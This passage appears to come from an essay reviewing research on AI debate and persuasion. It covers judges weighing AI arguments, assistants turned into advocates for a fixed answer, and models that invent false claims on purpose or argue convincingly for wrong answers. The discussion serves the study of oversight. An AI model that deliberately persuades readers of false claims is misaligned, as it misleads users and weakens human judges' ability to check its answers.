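Judges in a debate also aren't told which answer the AI itself would have given, which would be useful to know. Debate experiments give the right and wrong answers equal support, while most users consult a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of judges who had answers from an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and concludes that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful help.

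### Persuaders and assistants

Researchers told most of the models in these experiments which side to take. But an assistant that explains its answer normally argues for the answer it found most likely. If it is usually right, its arguments will favour the truth more often than not, even when readers can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

An assistant also isn't told to win the argument, but this may matter less than it seems. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told only to inform people still reduced their belief in conspiracy theories, without a substantial loss of effect. And researchers turn an assistant into an advocate when they fix the answer first and ask it to explain why that answer is correct, as Kim and Palod did. Readers face the same difficulty whether the AI invented a false claim on purpose or made a mistake, because either can look like information.

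Instructing an assistant to use only accurate claims is less likely to help with its unintentional mistakes. The instruction worked on GPT-4o because the model could often identify which of its claims were false and leave them out. A model that hasn't detected its error in an integral can include the wrong step despite the instruction, and still give the reader a convincing argument for the wrong answer.
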